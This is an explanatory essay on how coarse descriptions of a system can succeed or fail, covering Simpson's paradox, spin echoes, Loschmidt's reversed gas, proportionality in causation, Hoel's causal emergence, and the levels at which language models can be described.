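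Suppose the numbers in the table stay the same, but the rows now stand for patients whose blood pressure was low or high *after* treatment, and a coin toss decided who got which treatment. B left 270 of its 350 patients with low blood pressure, and A left only 87. Patients with low blood pressure recovered more often, so part of B's benefit came from lowering it. Comparing patients with the same blood pressure removes this part of the benefit, so the overall figures are now the right ones to use, and B is the better treatment.

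Pearl's rule for choosing between the tables, the back-door criterion, uses a diagram in which arrows run from causes to effects. Any path from treatment to outcome that starts with an arrow pointing into the treatment can create a misleading association. One should split the data by a third variable if the treatment does not affect that variable and splitting blocks every such path. Stone size meets the criterion because it influenced both the doctors' choice of treatment and the outcome, and that choice did not influence it. Blood pressure after treatment fails the criterion because the treatment affects it.

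Grouping patients by a variable can mislead even when that variable was recorded before treatment. Suppose a hospital records which patients had a scan before treatment. Anxious patients often ask for scans and also tend to ask for treatment B, while patients with a hidden illness often need scans and also recover badly. The scan affects neither the treatment nor the recovery. Among patients who had a scan, those who were not anxious are more likely to have had the hidden illness, so grouping by scans creates an association between treatment and recovery that has nothing to do with how well the treatments work. Pearl compares this to two independent coins. If we know that at least one landed tails, then learning that the first is heads tells us that the second is tails.

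Splitting the data further can reverse the result again. In one of Pearl's examples, students who smoke get higher grades than those who don't, but lower grades within each age group, and higher grades again within each combination of age and parents' income. Bottou raises the same worry about the kidney stone data, where an experienced surgeon's availability could have affected both the choice of treatment and its success. Nobody can rule this out from the table, but assigning treatments at random would have prevented it, because no characteristic of the patient or the hospital could then influence the choice.

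The reversal seems impossible because it appears to violate a principle that is true of actions. Pearl proves that an action that makes an outcome more likely in every group also makes it more likely in the whole population, provided the action doesn't change the relative sizes of the groups. Giving everyone treatment A leaves the number of large stones unchanged, so the principle applies. It doesn't apply to a comparison of patients who happened to receive A with those who happened to receive B, because the comparison is not an action and the two sets of patients contain different shares of large stones.

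### Hidden order: the spin echo

A total can also hide an orderly arrangement of its parts. Hahn (1950), in *Spin Echoes*, studied the nuclei of atoms in liquids such as glycerine. A hydrogen nucleus acts like a tiny magnet. In a strong magnetic field its axis turns around the direction of the field, as the axis of a leaning top turns around the vertical, and it turns faster where the field is stronger. The experiment has four steps:

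1. The nuclei start with a small total magnetisation along the field. A short pulse of radio waves tips it through 90 degrees. The total magnetisation now sweeps around at right angles to the field and produces a voltage in a coil around the sample.
2. The field is slightly uneven, so nuclei in different places turn at slightly different speeds. They fan out until their contributions cancel, and the voltage dies away.
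3. At time τ after the first pulse, the experimenter applies a second one.
4. Nobody touches the sample again, but at time 2τ the voltage returns for a moment. Hahn called this an echo.

The Swiss university EPFL describes a later version of the experiment that shows the mechanism most clearly. In this version, the second pulse turns the nuclei through 180 degrees. In an example with four nuclei, we measure each nucleus's angle relative to the average rotation. The second pulse comes after 5 milliseconds (ms) and reverses the sign of every angle.

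| Speed relative to average | Angle before the second pulse | Angle just after it | Angle at 10 ms |
|---|---|---|---|
| +27° per ms | +135° | −135° | 0° |
| +9° per ms | +45° | −45° | 0° |
| −9° per ms | −45° | +45° | 0° |
| −27° per ms | −135° | +135° | 0° |

At 5 ms the four nuclei point to the four corners of a square, so their total is exactly zero both before and after the pulse. The pulse moves the fastest nucleus from furthest ahead to furthest behind. Because it is still the fastest, it catches up at the same moment as the others. These four would also line up after 20 ms without a second pulse, but a real sample contains too many different speeds for this to happen.

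Hahn himself used two identical 90-degree pulses. In the simplest case, a nucleus whose speed differs from the average by δ then contributes a signal at time *t* proportional to

sin(δτ) sin(δ(*t* − τ)) = ½ cos(δ(*t* − 2τ)) − ½ cos(δ*t*).

When *t* = 2τ, the first term equals ½ for every nucleus, whatever its speed. The second term differs from one nucleus to the next and averages to nearly zero. The echo therefore reaches half the strength of the original signal.

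A sample whose nuclei point in random directions also has a total magnetisation of zero, but the same second pulse would produce no echo there. The total magnetisation therefore fails the closure test, because two micro-states with the same total respond differently to the same pulse. Without a second pulse, neither sample gives a signal, so the failure can't be observed.

The missing information is the relation between each nucleus's speed and its angle, and keeping it does not require following nuclei individually. Hahn grouped the nuclei that turn at the same speed and represented each group by a single arrow. While the sum of the arrows shrinks to zero, each arrow keeps nearly its full length and only changes direction. Each arrow is still a macro-state covering an enormous number of nuclei, and together the arrows are enough to predict the echo.

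The calculated entropy also depends on the choice of macro-state. An entropy calculated from the total magnetisation alone rises as the signal fades and falls again as the echo forms, although the sample has not given up any disorder to its surroundings. An entropy calculated from Hahn's groups stays almost constant throughout. Philosophers of physics have drawn conclusions about coarse-graining in general from the experiment, and Lavis (2003) re-examines these in *The spin-echo system reconsidered*.

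Some of the order does disappear. Neighbouring nuclei disturb each other's rotation irregularly, and molecules drift to places where the field is different. In simple cases the strength of the echo, relative to the original signal, is e^(−2τ/*T*₂), where τ is the gap between the two pulses and *T*₂ is the time constant of this loss. If *T*₂ is 100 ms, a second pulse after 5 ms recovers 90 per cent of the signal, and one after 50 ms recovers 37 per cent. Hahn could repeat the experiment with different gaps to measure how fast the nuclei lost their order, separately from how fast they fanned out.

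### Unusual micro-states: Loschmidt's reversed gas

In 1876 Josef Loschmidt described a more drastic reversal as an objection to his colleague Ludwig Boltzmann, who had tried to derive from mechanics the law that entropy increases. Suppose a partition confines a gas to the left half of a jar. Someone removes the partition, and after a minute the gas fills the jar. If the velocity of every molecule is then reversed at once, the molecules retrace their paths, because the laws of mechanics work equally well in both directions. A minute later they are all back in the left half.

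Reversing every molecule's direction of motion doesn't change its position or speed. The density, pressure and temperature of the gas are therefore the same immediately after the reversal as before, and someone who knows only these quantities would wrongly predict that the gas will stay spread out.

The usual reply, which goes back to Boltzmann, is that such micro-states exist but are extraordinarily rare. Under the laws of mechanics, a set of micro-states keeps the same volume in the space of all positions and velocities as it evolves. The micro-states that will have all their molecules in the left half in one minute therefore take up exactly as much volume as those that have them there already. If each of *N* molecules is equally likely to be in either half, their share of the total is 1 in 2ᴺ. For 100 molecules, that is about 1 in 10³⁰. For a litre of air, the denominator has about 7 ×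 10²¹ zeros.

Information Philosopher's *Irreversibility* gives the example of shaking 50 white and 50 black balls in a box, then pouring 50 into each of two smaller boxes. The chance that the colours separate perfectly is about 2 in 10²⁹. Philosophers call behaviour typical if nearly all the micro-states in a macro-state lead to it. In this sense, gases typically spread and balls typically stay mixed.

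The exceptions make up a tiny share of the possible micro-states, but this makes them unlikely to occur only if nothing has favoured them. Applying the same count to the past shows how easily this assumption can fail. If we traced the motion backwards without a partition, nearly all the micro-states with the gas in the left half would come from a gas that filled the jar, but the actual gas was in the left half because someone had put it there.

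Nobody can reverse the velocities of all the molecules in a gas, and because of sensitive dependence, a small error in a few of them would soon stop the gas from retracing its path. Whether anyone has done this with nuclei is disputed. The philosopher Katie Robertson presented Hahn's experiment as a realisation of Loschmidt's idea. Jeener (2023), in *More on the demons of thermodynamics*, objects that Hahn described nuclei that do not interact, each turning in its own local field, and that nothing in his account violates the second law of thermodynamics. However, Waugh, Rhim and Pines, in *Spin Echoes and Loschmidt's Paradox*, describe other echoes that return interacting nuclei to an earlier state, and say it is unknown whether every isolated system allows this in principle.

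Selection can pick out the exceptions to a pattern that holds on average. Suppose an antibiotic kills all but one in ten million bacteria. In an infection of a billion bacteria, about a hundred survive. If the survivors multiply and pass on their resistance, the drug is useless against the population they produce, even though it killed nearly all the original bacteria.

A process that builds on partial successes can reach extremely rare states. The chance of getting 100 heads when tossing 100 coins is about 1 in 10³⁰. But if someone keeps every coin that lands heads and tosses only the others again, all 100 will show heads after about eight rounds on average. A pattern that holds for nearly all micro-states is therefore unreliable wherever something searches for the exceptions, as a burglar does when trying combinations on a lock. To judge whether the pattern will hold, one needs to know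 how the micro-state came about as well as how many micro-states fit the pattern.

### Correlations at every scale

Averages are reliable mainly because the parts of a system vary more or less independently. In *Emergence of simplicity and complexity*, Bar-Yam (2018) explains that most microscopic detail makes no difference at large scales, so a few parameters are enough to describe a system at those scales. For example, a single atom's vibrations generally don't affect an organism's behaviour. He adds that describing one behaviour sometimes requires more than one level.

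Averaging works best when the parts are far smaller than the whole. A cubic millimetre of air contains about 2.5 × 10¹⁶ molecules, enough for their differences to cancel, yet it is tiny compared with a room. A forecaster can therefore treat the air as having a definite density at every point.

An average over many parts is usually more predictable than any single part, but this difference can disappear when the parts vary together. Suppose a square grid has a million atoms, 1,000 on each side, and each atom's magnetism is equally likely to point up (+1) or down (−1). If the atoms vary independently, the average over the grid is typically about 0.001 away from zero. If they point the same way within blocks of ten by ten, there are only 10,000 independent blocks, and the typical deviation rises to 0.01. This is still small because the blocks are much smaller than the grid.

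At a critical point, such as the temperature of about 770 °C at which iron loses its permanent magnetism, there is no such typical block, because patches of aligned atoms occur at every size up to that of the whole system. In the Ising model, the standard simplified model of a magnet, the average over a grid 1,000 atoms wide at its critical point still typically deviates from zero by about 0.4. Making the grid ten times wider would reduce this deviation by only a quarter, compared with tenfold for independent atoms.

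At a critical point, a single average taken at one convenient scale stops being a good summary, but some other coarse descriptions still work. The deviation shrinks with the size of the grid according to a simple law, and very different materials share laws of this kind. Physicists find these laws by coarse-graining repeatedly, from one scale to the next, a method called renormalisation. As Bar-Yam says, renormalisation seeks to determine which microscopic details matter, rather than assuming that they are all irrelevant.

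### Which failures leave a sign

Correlations across scales are the easiest of these problems to notice. The test is to average the data over blocks of two sizes and compare the standard deviations of the averages. If the larger blocks contain 100 times as many parts and the parts are independent, the standard deviation should be a tenth as large. If it shrinks much less than that, the parts are not independent at that scale.

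Mixed groups can be detected from overall results only if the mixture changes or the same individuals appear more than once. Gardner notes in *Simpson's Paradox* that reversals are most likely when the groups have very different rates and their proportions change a lot over time. So if a hospital's overall success rate jumps when it changes its referral policy, the rate may be combining different groups of patients. If each patient on treatment A could have had two independent operations under the same conditions, 61.6 per cent would have had two successes, compared with 60.8 per cent if everyone's chance had been 78 per cent. A badly grouped chain can be detected in a similar way, because its behaviour depends on its history. But each patient in a table like Charig's appears only once, as a success or a failure, so a mixture of high and low chances looks exactly like a single chance in between.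 Even the full table, split by stone size, doesn't show which figures to act on.

The present total can't reveal hidden order, because it is zero whether the nuclei are fanned out or truly disordered. Earlier totals are more useful. Hahn's signals lasted longer in a more uniform field, which suggests that much of the decay came from differences in speed and was not a permanent loss. The direct test is to apply a second pulse and see whether an echo appears. This works only if the experimenter knows which disturbance to try, and the absence of an echo after one kind of pulse doesn't rule out an echo after another kind.

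At the moment of reversal, the gas's density, pressure and temperature do not show that it has been reversed. If the molecules later begin to gather on the left, an observer has good reason to suspect that someone prepared the gas, because the probability of this happening by chance is one in 2ᴺ. But by then the prediction has failed, and the only earlier evidence would have been a record of how the gas was prepared.

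## Which level explains an event

The most detailed description of an event can be a poor explanation of it. Putnam (1975), in *Mind, Language and Reality*, imagines a board with a round hole one inch across and a square hole one inch high. A cubical peg with sides of 15/16 of an inch goes through the square hole but not the round one, because the diagonal of its face is about 1.33 inches. The explanation requires only these dimensions and the fact that the peg and the board stay rigid.

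Someone with enough computing power could instead list the position and velocity of every particle in the peg and the board, and calculate that the peg never gets through the round hole. Putnam thought this calculation was either no explanation or a terrible one. It buries the peg's shape among a vast number of irrelevant facts, and it covers only one peg pushed in one way, while the geometrical explanation holds equally well for pegs of steel, oak or ice.

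But the geometric explanation assumes that the peg is rigid. Explaining why it is rigid, when a rubber peg would squeeze through, requires describing how its molecules hold together. Putnam's example shows that a description of the particles is the wrong answer to one question about the peg, but it doesn't show how to tell which questions such a description does answer.

### Enough detail and no more

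In 1992 the philosopher Stephen Yablo proposed a general principle, which he illustrated with a pigeon called Sophie, who has learned to peck only at red targets. She sees a scarlet target and pecks. According to *Proportionality* (2021), a philosophy blog post, Yablo held that it is at least better to say the target's red colour caused the peck than to say its scarlet colour did, and he also made the stronger claim that the statement about scarlet is false.

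Yablo's reason is that a cause should be proportional to its effect, containing enough for the effect and no more. "The target was red" is proportional to Sophie's pecking. "The target was scarlet" is too specific, because she would have pecked at crimson as well, and "the target was coloured" is too general, because she ignores green.

James Woodward, another philosopher, includes proportionality in his interventionist theory of causation. In this theory, X causes Y if some intervention on X would change Y. An intervention sets the value of X without affecting Y by any other route. Proportionality then requires changes in the cause to line up with changes in the effect:

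| Target | Is it red? | Is it scarlet? | Does Sophie peck? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scarlet | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Crimson | Yes | No | Yes |
| Green | No | No | No |

The answers to "is it red?" match Sophie's behaviour in every row. Replacing scarlet with crimson changes the answer to "is it scarlet?" but not whether she pecks. Replacing scarlet with green changes both, so by Woodward's basic test scarlet is a cause too. This makes Yablo's weaker claim more plausible than his stronger one. Saying that scarlet caused the pecking is true but misleading about what Sophie responds to.

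Fine-grained variables can line up with the effect too, so lining up does not by itself favour the coarse description. A variable that records the exact shade of the target also predicts every peck, and so would one that records the state of every particle in the room. We can rule these out only by adding that a cause should contain no irrelevant detail. Woodward later drops this requirement and says only that proportionality permits coarse variables. Some object that complete physical descriptions would then be the best explanations, and he replies that nobody ever has one. That is a good practical reason to use coarse explanations, but it is weaker than Putnam's claim that the particle story would be a bad explanation even if we had it.

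Removing irrelevant detail can also go too far. Suppose Sophie also pecks whenever someone tickles her. "The target was red or someone tickled her" is then less specific than "the target was red" and matches her pecking even better, but nobody would offer it to explain this peck. Yablo (2001), in *Superproportionality and mind-body relations*, discusses a related worry that if the details of a person's neurons are superfluous to explaining an action, what the person's thought is about may be superfluous too. Yablo replies that this perverts the proportionality principle, and that the perverted version would abolish every causal relation. Proportionality therefore needs some independent limit on which variables are candidates.

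The principle can also favour the finer level. Eberhardt and Lee (2022), in *Causal Emergence*, use the example of total cholesterol, which combines low-density lipoprotein (LDL) and high-density lipoprotein (HDL). If LDL raises the risk of heart disease and HDL lowers it, a diet that reduces total cholesterol by cutting LDL would help the patient, while one that achieves the same reduction by cutting HDL would do harm. Lowering total cholesterol has no definite effect unless the kind is specified, so the better description of the cause gives the amounts of LDL and HDL separately. Eberhardt and Lee suggest that this sort of ambiguity led researchers to stop treating total cholesterol as the relevant cause.

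### The exclusion argument

Yablo meant proportionality to answer an argument that higher-level causes are redundant. An older version of the problem, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mental Causation* takes from Campbell, consists of four statements that cannot all be true: the body is material, the mind is spiritual, the two interact, and spirit and matter do not interact. Denying that the mind is spiritual removes the contradiction, but Jaegwon Kim's exclusion argument raises a problem even for people who deny it.

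Suppose Ann is thirsty and reaches for a glass. The argument has five premises:

1. **Supervenience.** Ann's thirst depends on her brain, so it could not have been different unless her brain had been different.
2. **Distinctness.** Her thirst is not identical to her particular brain state, because many other brain states would also have made her thirsty.
3. **Completeness of physics.** Every physical event that has a cause has a sufficient physical cause. Her brain state, together with her physical surroundings, is therefore enough to make her arm move.
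4. **Exclusion.** If an event has a sufficient cause, nothing distinct from that cause also causes it, unless the event is overdetermined, like a death from two bullets that strike at once and would each have killed.
5. **No systematic overdetermination.** Ordinary actions are not like the two bullets.

It follows that Ann's thirst did not cause her arm to move. Her thirst also cannot cause a later mental state, such as relief, because it would have to cause the brain state on which relief depends, and the same argument rules that out. Philosophers often call the third premise the causal closure of physics, but it has nothing to do with whether a system's coarse state is enough to predict its later coarse states.

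The argument applies beyond minds. An adder in a chip also depends on its transistors without being identical to them, so the same reasoning would imply that adders, hearts and storms have no effects. Someone who accepts the other premises can still hold that thirst is a cause by rejecting the premise that it is distinct from the brain state.

Most replies attack the exclusion premise instead. Robertson and Wilson point out that explanations at different levels need not compete. A bushfire probably started from either lightning or a discarded match, so evidence for one counts against the other, but lightning and climate change can both help explain the same fire. This example doesn't fully match Kim's case, because lightning and a dry climate are separate conditions that work together, whereas thirst and its brain state are each supposed to be sufficient at the same moment. Yablo's pigeon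 example is closer. The target's scarlet colour was sufficient for the peck, but no one concludes that its redness was irrelevant, because being scarlet is a way of being red.

Interventionists have a more systematic reply. They test whether thirst causes reaching by changing the thirst. If they give Ann a drink, for instance, she no longer reaches. Kim's argument seems to require also that thirst make a difference while her brain state stays the same. The first premise makes that test impossible, so it is unfair to count failing it against thirst. Thirst is also a more proportionate cause than the exact brain state, because Ann would still have reached for the glass if a few neurons had fired slightly differently but she had still been thirsty.

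Critics answer that giving Ann a drink is a "fat-handed" intervention. Dewhurst (2020) explains in *Causal Emergence and Real Patterns* that anything that changes a higher-level state must change the lower-level state beneath it at the same time. If patients recover after taking a pill with two active ingredients, we can't tell from their recovery which ingredient worked. The drink likewise changes both Ann's thirst and her neurons, so her behaviour doesn't show that the thirst itself had any effect.

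Interventionists can relax the definition of an intervention so that changes in the supervenience base don't count as another route to the effect. They can argue that thirst can't be changed without changing its neural basis, whereas the two ingredients of a pill can be given separately. But the relaxed test then gives the same result whether thirst has causal power of its own or merely accompanies the neurons that cause the behaviour. Tiehen (2011), in *Disproportional mental causation*, argues that mental states sometimes cause effects to which they are not proportional, which is a problem for any account that makes mental and physical causes compete, including Yablo's. He prefers accounts that reject the competition.

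The interventionist reply is convincing as an account of explanation, because we learn from "she was thirsty" what would have changed Ann's behaviour. It is much less convincing as proof that thirst has causal power beyond that of her neurons, and many interventionists would say they never meant to prove this.

### Measuring causes in bits

Some researchers have tried to settle the question quantitatively. In 2013 the neuroscientist Erik Hoel and his colleagues proposed a theory of causal emergence, in which a coarse description can have stronger causal relationships than the fine one. *When the map is better than the territory* (Hoel, 2016) compares levels by their effective information, which is the number of bits a system's next state carries about its present state when an experimenter sets the present state at random, with every state equally likely.

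Consider a system with four states. States 1, 2 and 3 move at random among themselves, and state 4 stays put:

| Present state | Next is 1 | Next is 2 | Next is 3 | Next is 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 0 |
| 2 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 0 |
| 3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 0 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

If the experimenter sets each state a quarter of the time, each state also comes next a quarter of the time. Someone who doesn't know the present state therefore has log₂ 4 = 2 bits of uncertainty about the next one. Someone who does know it has log₂ 3, or about 1.585, bits of uncertainty in three cases out of four and none in the other, which averages 1.189 bits. The effective information is the difference:

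2 − 1.189 = 0.811 bits.

A coarser description puts states 1, 2 and 3 into group A and state 4 into group B. Each group always leads to itself. If the experimenter sets each group half the time, there is 1 bit of uncertainty about the next group, and knowing the present group removes all of it. The effective information is therefore 1 bit, so by this measure the coarse description is causally stronger.

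Hoel splits effective information into two factors, the size of the description and its effectiveness. The size is log₂ *n* bits for *n* states. The effectiveness is a number from 0 to 1 that falls when transitions are random or when different states lead to the same next state. Grouping the four states into two reduces the size from 2 bits to 1 but raises the effectiveness from 0.41 to 1. With 999 random states and one fixed state, the effective information of the fine description drops to about 0.011 bits, while the two-group description still has 1 bit.

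A coarse description can have more effective information than the fine one even when the fine level is deterministic. In one of Hoel's examples, a network of six logic gates has only 2.43 bits because many of its states lead to the same next state. A coarse description of the network, in which each state leads to a different next state, has 3 bits.

In a later essay, Hoel compares a coarse description to an error-correcting code. A noisy telephone line can carry a message reliably if the sender uses only signals that the receiver can still tell apart. In the four-state system, an experimenter can't control which of states 1, 2 and 3 comes next, but can control whether the system is in A or B.

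### Where the extra information comes from

The comparison above used different interventions for the two levels. Setting each of the four states a quarter of the time puts the system in group A three-quarters of the time, because A contains three of the states. If the groups keep those weights, the uncertainty about the next group is

¾ log₂(4/3) + ¼ log₂ 4 = 0.811 bits,

and knowing the present group again removes all of it. The coarse value is now also 0.811 bits, exactly the same as the fine one.

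The calculation also works in the other direction. Setting each group half the time amounts to setting states 1, 2 and 3 with probability 1/6 each and state 4 with probability 1/2. With these weights, the fine description also gives 1 bit:

| How the experimenter sets the system | Four states | Two groups |
|---|---|---|
| Each state equally often | 0.811 bits | 0.811 bits |
| Each group equally often | 1 bit | 1 bit |

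The fine and coarse values match in each row. Hoel's gain comes from comparing the fine value in the top row with the coarse value in the bottom row, so it results from the choice of interventions.

The computer scientist Scott Aaronson made this criticism in a 2017 blog post, *Higher-level causation exists (but I wish it didn't)*, where he calls the result "a normalization issue". He points out that if the coarse interventions have to match the fine ones, the complete micro-state must predict at least as well as any summary of it, since anyone who has the micro-state can work out the summary. He accepts ordinary higher-level causes, such as scratching his nose because it itched, but denies that they pose any difficulty for the view that physics governs the particles in his nose.

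Hoel anticipated part of the objection in his paper, suggesting that nature itself may sometimes intervene in a way that makes the macro-states equally likely. Aaronson answers that unknown natural causes could just as well produce many other distributions. Hoel sent him a five-page response and maintains in *A primer on causal emergence* that the criticism rests on a misunderstanding of the theory.

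Hoel gives a better defence in a later paper, arguing that scientists choose interventions separately at each level. Someone testing a light switch sensibly tries "on" and "off" about equally often, without weighting them by how many arrangements of atoms count as each. But flipping the switch also rearranges its atoms, and with the same flips the atomic description would carry at least as much information about the bulb.

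Dewhurst accepts that effective information can show which description is most useful for predicting and controlling a system. But he calls the result epistemic emergence, meaning that it concerns our knowledge, because grouping the states changes only how we describe the system. In his view, Hoel has found a way to measure Dennett's real patterns but has not found any new causal powers.

Hoel defines an intervention on a macro-state by averaging the effects of setting each micro-state in it, with equal weights. Eberhardt and Lee trace further problems to this averaging and to the weights, which Hoel adds from outside the system. Under this definition, setting a thermostat to a certain temperature would have the average effect of all the arrangements of molecules with that temperature, including very uneven ones that no thermostat would produce.

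Such averages can also hide real differences, as with total cholesterol. Suppose state 1 leads to states 1 and 2 with equal probability, state 2 leads to states 1, 2 and 3 with probabilities 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2, and state 3 stays put. The effective information is 0.73 bits for the three separate states and 0.76 bits if states 1 and 2 are grouped, so by this measure the grouped description is better. But the instruction "put the system in the group" is ambiguous, because the system moves directly to state 3 a fifth of the time from state 2 and never from state 1.

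Eberhardt and Lee also show that the chosen level can depend on how often someone looks. Suppose state 1 moves to state 2, state 2 moves to state 3, and states 3 and 4 stay put. Over one step, the four separate states have 1.5 bits of effective information, more than any grouping. Someone who looks only at every other step finds that states 1, 2 and 3 all lead to state 3. The four states then have only 0.81 bits, while grouping the first three and leaving state 4 on its own gives 1 bit, so causal emergence appears only because the observer skipped a step.

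### Hoel's revised theory

Hoel (2025) responds to several of these objections in *Causal Emergence 2.0*. He no longer counts the size of the description and scores each level by its effectiveness alone. The new theory is based on the sufficiency and necessity of causes. A cause is sufficient to the extent that it makes its effect certain, and necessary to the extent that the effect would not have occurred without it. Hoel follows a path from the finest description to successively coarser ones and credits each level with what it adds to the score, instead of choosing a single best level. In the four-state system, the fine level contributes 0.41, and the steps up to the two groups contribute the remaining 0.59.

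Hoel still recommends equal weights at each level but says the theory no longer depends on them. The four-state system supports him, because with matching weights of 3/4 and 1/4 the effectiveness of the two groups is 0.81, still twice the fine level's 0.41. But both levels carry the same 0.811 bits, as before. Effectiveness rises because it is those bits divided by the most each description could carry, 2 bits for four states and 1 bit for two groups. Any grouping that reduces the number of states without losing information raises effectiveness in the same way.

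One of Hoel's examples has this feature. Eight states form two blocks of four, and each state moves at random within its block. Both the eight states and the two blocks have 1 bit of effective information, so there was no causal emergence under the old theory. The new score rises from 1/3 for the states to 1 for the blocks, which Hoel presents as an improvement. This is an improvement if causal strength means the share of a description's possible distinctions that make a reliable difference. But the higher score doesn't answer Aaronson's point that the coarse description contains no information about the future that the fine one lacks.

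The revision deals better with some of Eberhardt and Lee's concerns. It discards groupings whose behaviour is inconsistent with that of the fine description, which should remove many ambiguous ones. It also lets several levels contribute at once, whereas the old theory picked out only one. In the example of the skipped step, the new score selects the same two groups however often the system is observed, although the gain is 0.25 for single steps and 0.59 for double steps. The credit each level receives also depends on the path through the levels, and Hoel acknowledges that he has not yet found a way to combine all possible paths.

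Hoel thinks the new theory also handles Kim's argument better, because coarse levels now add to the fine level's causal contribution instead of replacing it. He stresses that this holds even when the coarse level is fully reducible to the fine one. Dewhurst's objection still applies, since the contributions come from comparing descriptions of a single process. Hoel concedes that causal emergence disappears if every fine state leads with certainty to its own unique successor. He doubts that this matters in practice, because only a closed model of the entire universe could be like that, and nobody would be outside it to intervene.

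### Complete data about a chip

Calculating effective information requires a full table of transitions. Jonas and Kording came close to testing whether data that complete is enough to find the right level. They used a simulated 6502, a chip that engineers already understand at every level, and ran ten simulated seconds each of Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall.

The researchers disabled a transistor by forcing it to stay on, and counted a game as stopped if the chip could no longer draw the game's first frame. Disabling any one of 200 transistors stopped two games, and disabling any one of another 186 stopped exactly one, though none of these transistors had a function specific to a game.

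They also treated each switch from off to on like the firing of a neuron and analysed the resulting signals with standard methods from neuroscience:

| Analysis | Result | What the chip is really like |
|---|---|---|
| Sorting transistors by their connections | Several apparent types | There is only one physical type |
| Comparing switching rates with the brightness of the latest pixel | A few transistors responded strongly to particular brightnesses | The five shown as examples do not directly control brightness |
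| Comparing 64 transistors with each other | Most pairs were almost unrelated, but the group was far from independent | The interactions are very simple |
| Averaging activity over regions of the chip | Rhythms resembling those of a brain | The rhythms are by-products of the computation |
| Testing whether one region's past helps to predict another | Some true influences, but none from the accumulator to the registers in Pitfall | The accumulator does affect the registers |
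| Reducing all the activity to six components | Some components matched the clock and the signal for reading or writing memory | Both signals exist, but they reveal little about how the chip processes information |

Several of these results are correct, but they failed to reveal how the chip works because the experiments varied the wrong things. Starting a game involves fetching instructions and adding, comparing and storing numbers many times, so a broken transistor that stops the game could belong to almost any of these operations. Jonas and Kording say that removing transistors would have been more informative if the chip had repeated a single mathematical operation at every step. They add that they could have searched for adders if they had known the chip had them. An adder is a pattern in how outputs change with inputs, and more data won't make that pattern obvious unless the inputs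 are varied separately.

One objection is that a brain is not a processor. Neurons are noisy, come in hundreds of types and have far more inputs than transistors. Brain regions may also be more specialised than regions of a chip, and if so, the same methods could work better on brains. Jonas and Kording accept many of these differences but reply that most should make the chip easier to understand, because it is small and deterministic and they could manipulate any part of it.

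Critics could also object that the researchers used the methods naively. They concede that turning transistor activity into artificial nerve signals may distort it, that their simulation was too slow for anyone to play the games, and that they looked only at the start-up phase. Newer methods might do better. The study is therefore evidence against relying on these analyses with such broad tasks, but it doesn't show that low-level data are useless, since the simulation itself required the complete wiring diagram.

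### Two questions about one penalty kick

The experiment with broken transistors explained why Donkey Kong failed to start instead of starting normally: a particular transistor was stuck. It did not explain why the chip gives 5 instead of 6 when it adds 2 and 3. Most "why" questions contrast two outcomes in this way, even if the speaker mentions only one. The right level of description is the one at which differences correspond to the difference between those outcomes.

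Eberhardt and Lee use a penalty kick in football to discuss cause and effect. Suppose a player shoots from 11 metres, and the ball crosses the line 30 centimetres inside the left-hand post. The goal is 7.32 metres wide, so the ball left the penalty spot at about 17 degrees to the left of centre.

The ball went left instead of right because the player decided to shoot left. If the player had decided to shoot right, the ball would almost certainly have gone right. Turning the shot by a degree or two either way would still have sent it left, so the exact angle is irrelevant, like the precise shade of Sophie's target.

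To explain why the ball went in instead of hitting the post, we have to describe precisely how the foot struck it, because turning the shot outwards by about 1.4 degrees would have sent it into the post. The decision to shoot left doesn't explain the difference, since the player would have made the same decision before a shot that hit the post.

The player's decision and the angle answer different questions about the same shot, so they are not competing explanations. The finer answer is not always better. Someone told only that the angle was 17 degrees to the left could infer that the ball went left, but would not know whether a shot at 16 degrees would also have gone left. To find out, they would have to work out where the ball would have gone at other angles and group all the angles that send it to the same side.

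## The levels at which a language model can be described

Like the penalty kick, a language model's text can be explained at several levels. What the network learned in training may explain why the model stated one fact instead of another, while the way a chip rounds numbers may explain why it used one of two equally good wordings.

### From voltages to a speaker

| Level | What a description mentions | Deterministic or random |
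|---|---|---|
| Hardware | Charge and voltages in the chips | Random fluctuations, almost all of which the gates remove |
| Floating-point arithmetic | Rounded numbers and the order of operations | Deterministic for a fixed order |
| Weights and activations | A mathematical function from text to probabilities | Deterministic |
| Features and circuits | Patterns of activations that stand for something, and the steps of computation they carry out | Deterministic but approximate |
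| Tokens | The text so far and the probability of each next token | Random, unless the software always takes the most probable token |
| The character | A speaker with opinions, knowledge and a manner | Random and approximate |

Computers store most of a network's numbers in floating-point form, which keeps a fixed number of significant digits. With three digits, 1,230 plus 23.4 comes to 1,250, because the exact answer of 1,253.4 doesn't fit. Rounding follows a fixed rule, so the same operations in the same order always give the same result. Researchers usually ignore rounding and describe the network with ordinary arithmetic, which is an idealisation because chips round their results.

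A feature is a pattern of activations that stands for something, and a circuit is a set of features whose interactions carry out a step of computation. In *Beyond Pattern Matching* (2026), Kelly reviews research at this level. One example is the induction head, a part of the network that continues repetitions. If "Ms Okafor" appears early in a text and "Ms" appears later, induction heads make "Okafor" more likely. A network can have far more features than neurons because features overlap. Researchers extracted more than 4,000 features from a small network with 512 neurons.

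Descriptions in terms of features and circuits are not closed. Kelly notes that even the most detailed circuit analyses leave much of the computation unexplained, and that repeated analyses of the same network yield overlapping but different sets of features. How a network is divided into features therefore depends partly on the method of analysis.

Randomness enters when the software picks a token. A setting called temperature controls how strongly the software favours probable tokens. If two tokens have probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2 at temperature 1, they have 0.94 and 0.06 at temperature 0.5, and 0.67 and 0.33 at temperature 2. At temperature 0 the software always picks the most probable token. The random numbers used to pick tokens usually come from an exact rule that starts from a number called the seed, so a deterministic process can produce this apparent randomness, as with the record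 of As and Bs.

Most people who chat with a model describe it at the highest level, as a speaker. If it has answered like a pirate for ten sentences, they expect it to do the same in the next one. Such predictions are often right, but they sometimes fail, and they don't give the exact words.

### An exact description that explains nothing

The token level has an exact and closed description. *Large Language Models as Markov Chains* (Zekri, Odonnat and colleagues, 2024) proves that any model that generates text one token at a time from a limited window is a Markov chain. Its state is the context, meaning all the text in the window.

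Suppose there are only two tokens, 0 and 1, and the window holds three tokens. There are 2 + 4 + 8 = 14 contexts of one, two or three tokens. When the window is full, each new token pushes out the oldest one. The context 101 can therefore lead only to 010 or 011, and the network computes the probability of each.

With 50,000 tokens and a window of 1,000, the number of full contexts is

50,000¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 10⁴⁶⁹⁹.

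Shorter contexts add almost nothing to this total. Each context can lead to 50,000 others, one for each possible next token.

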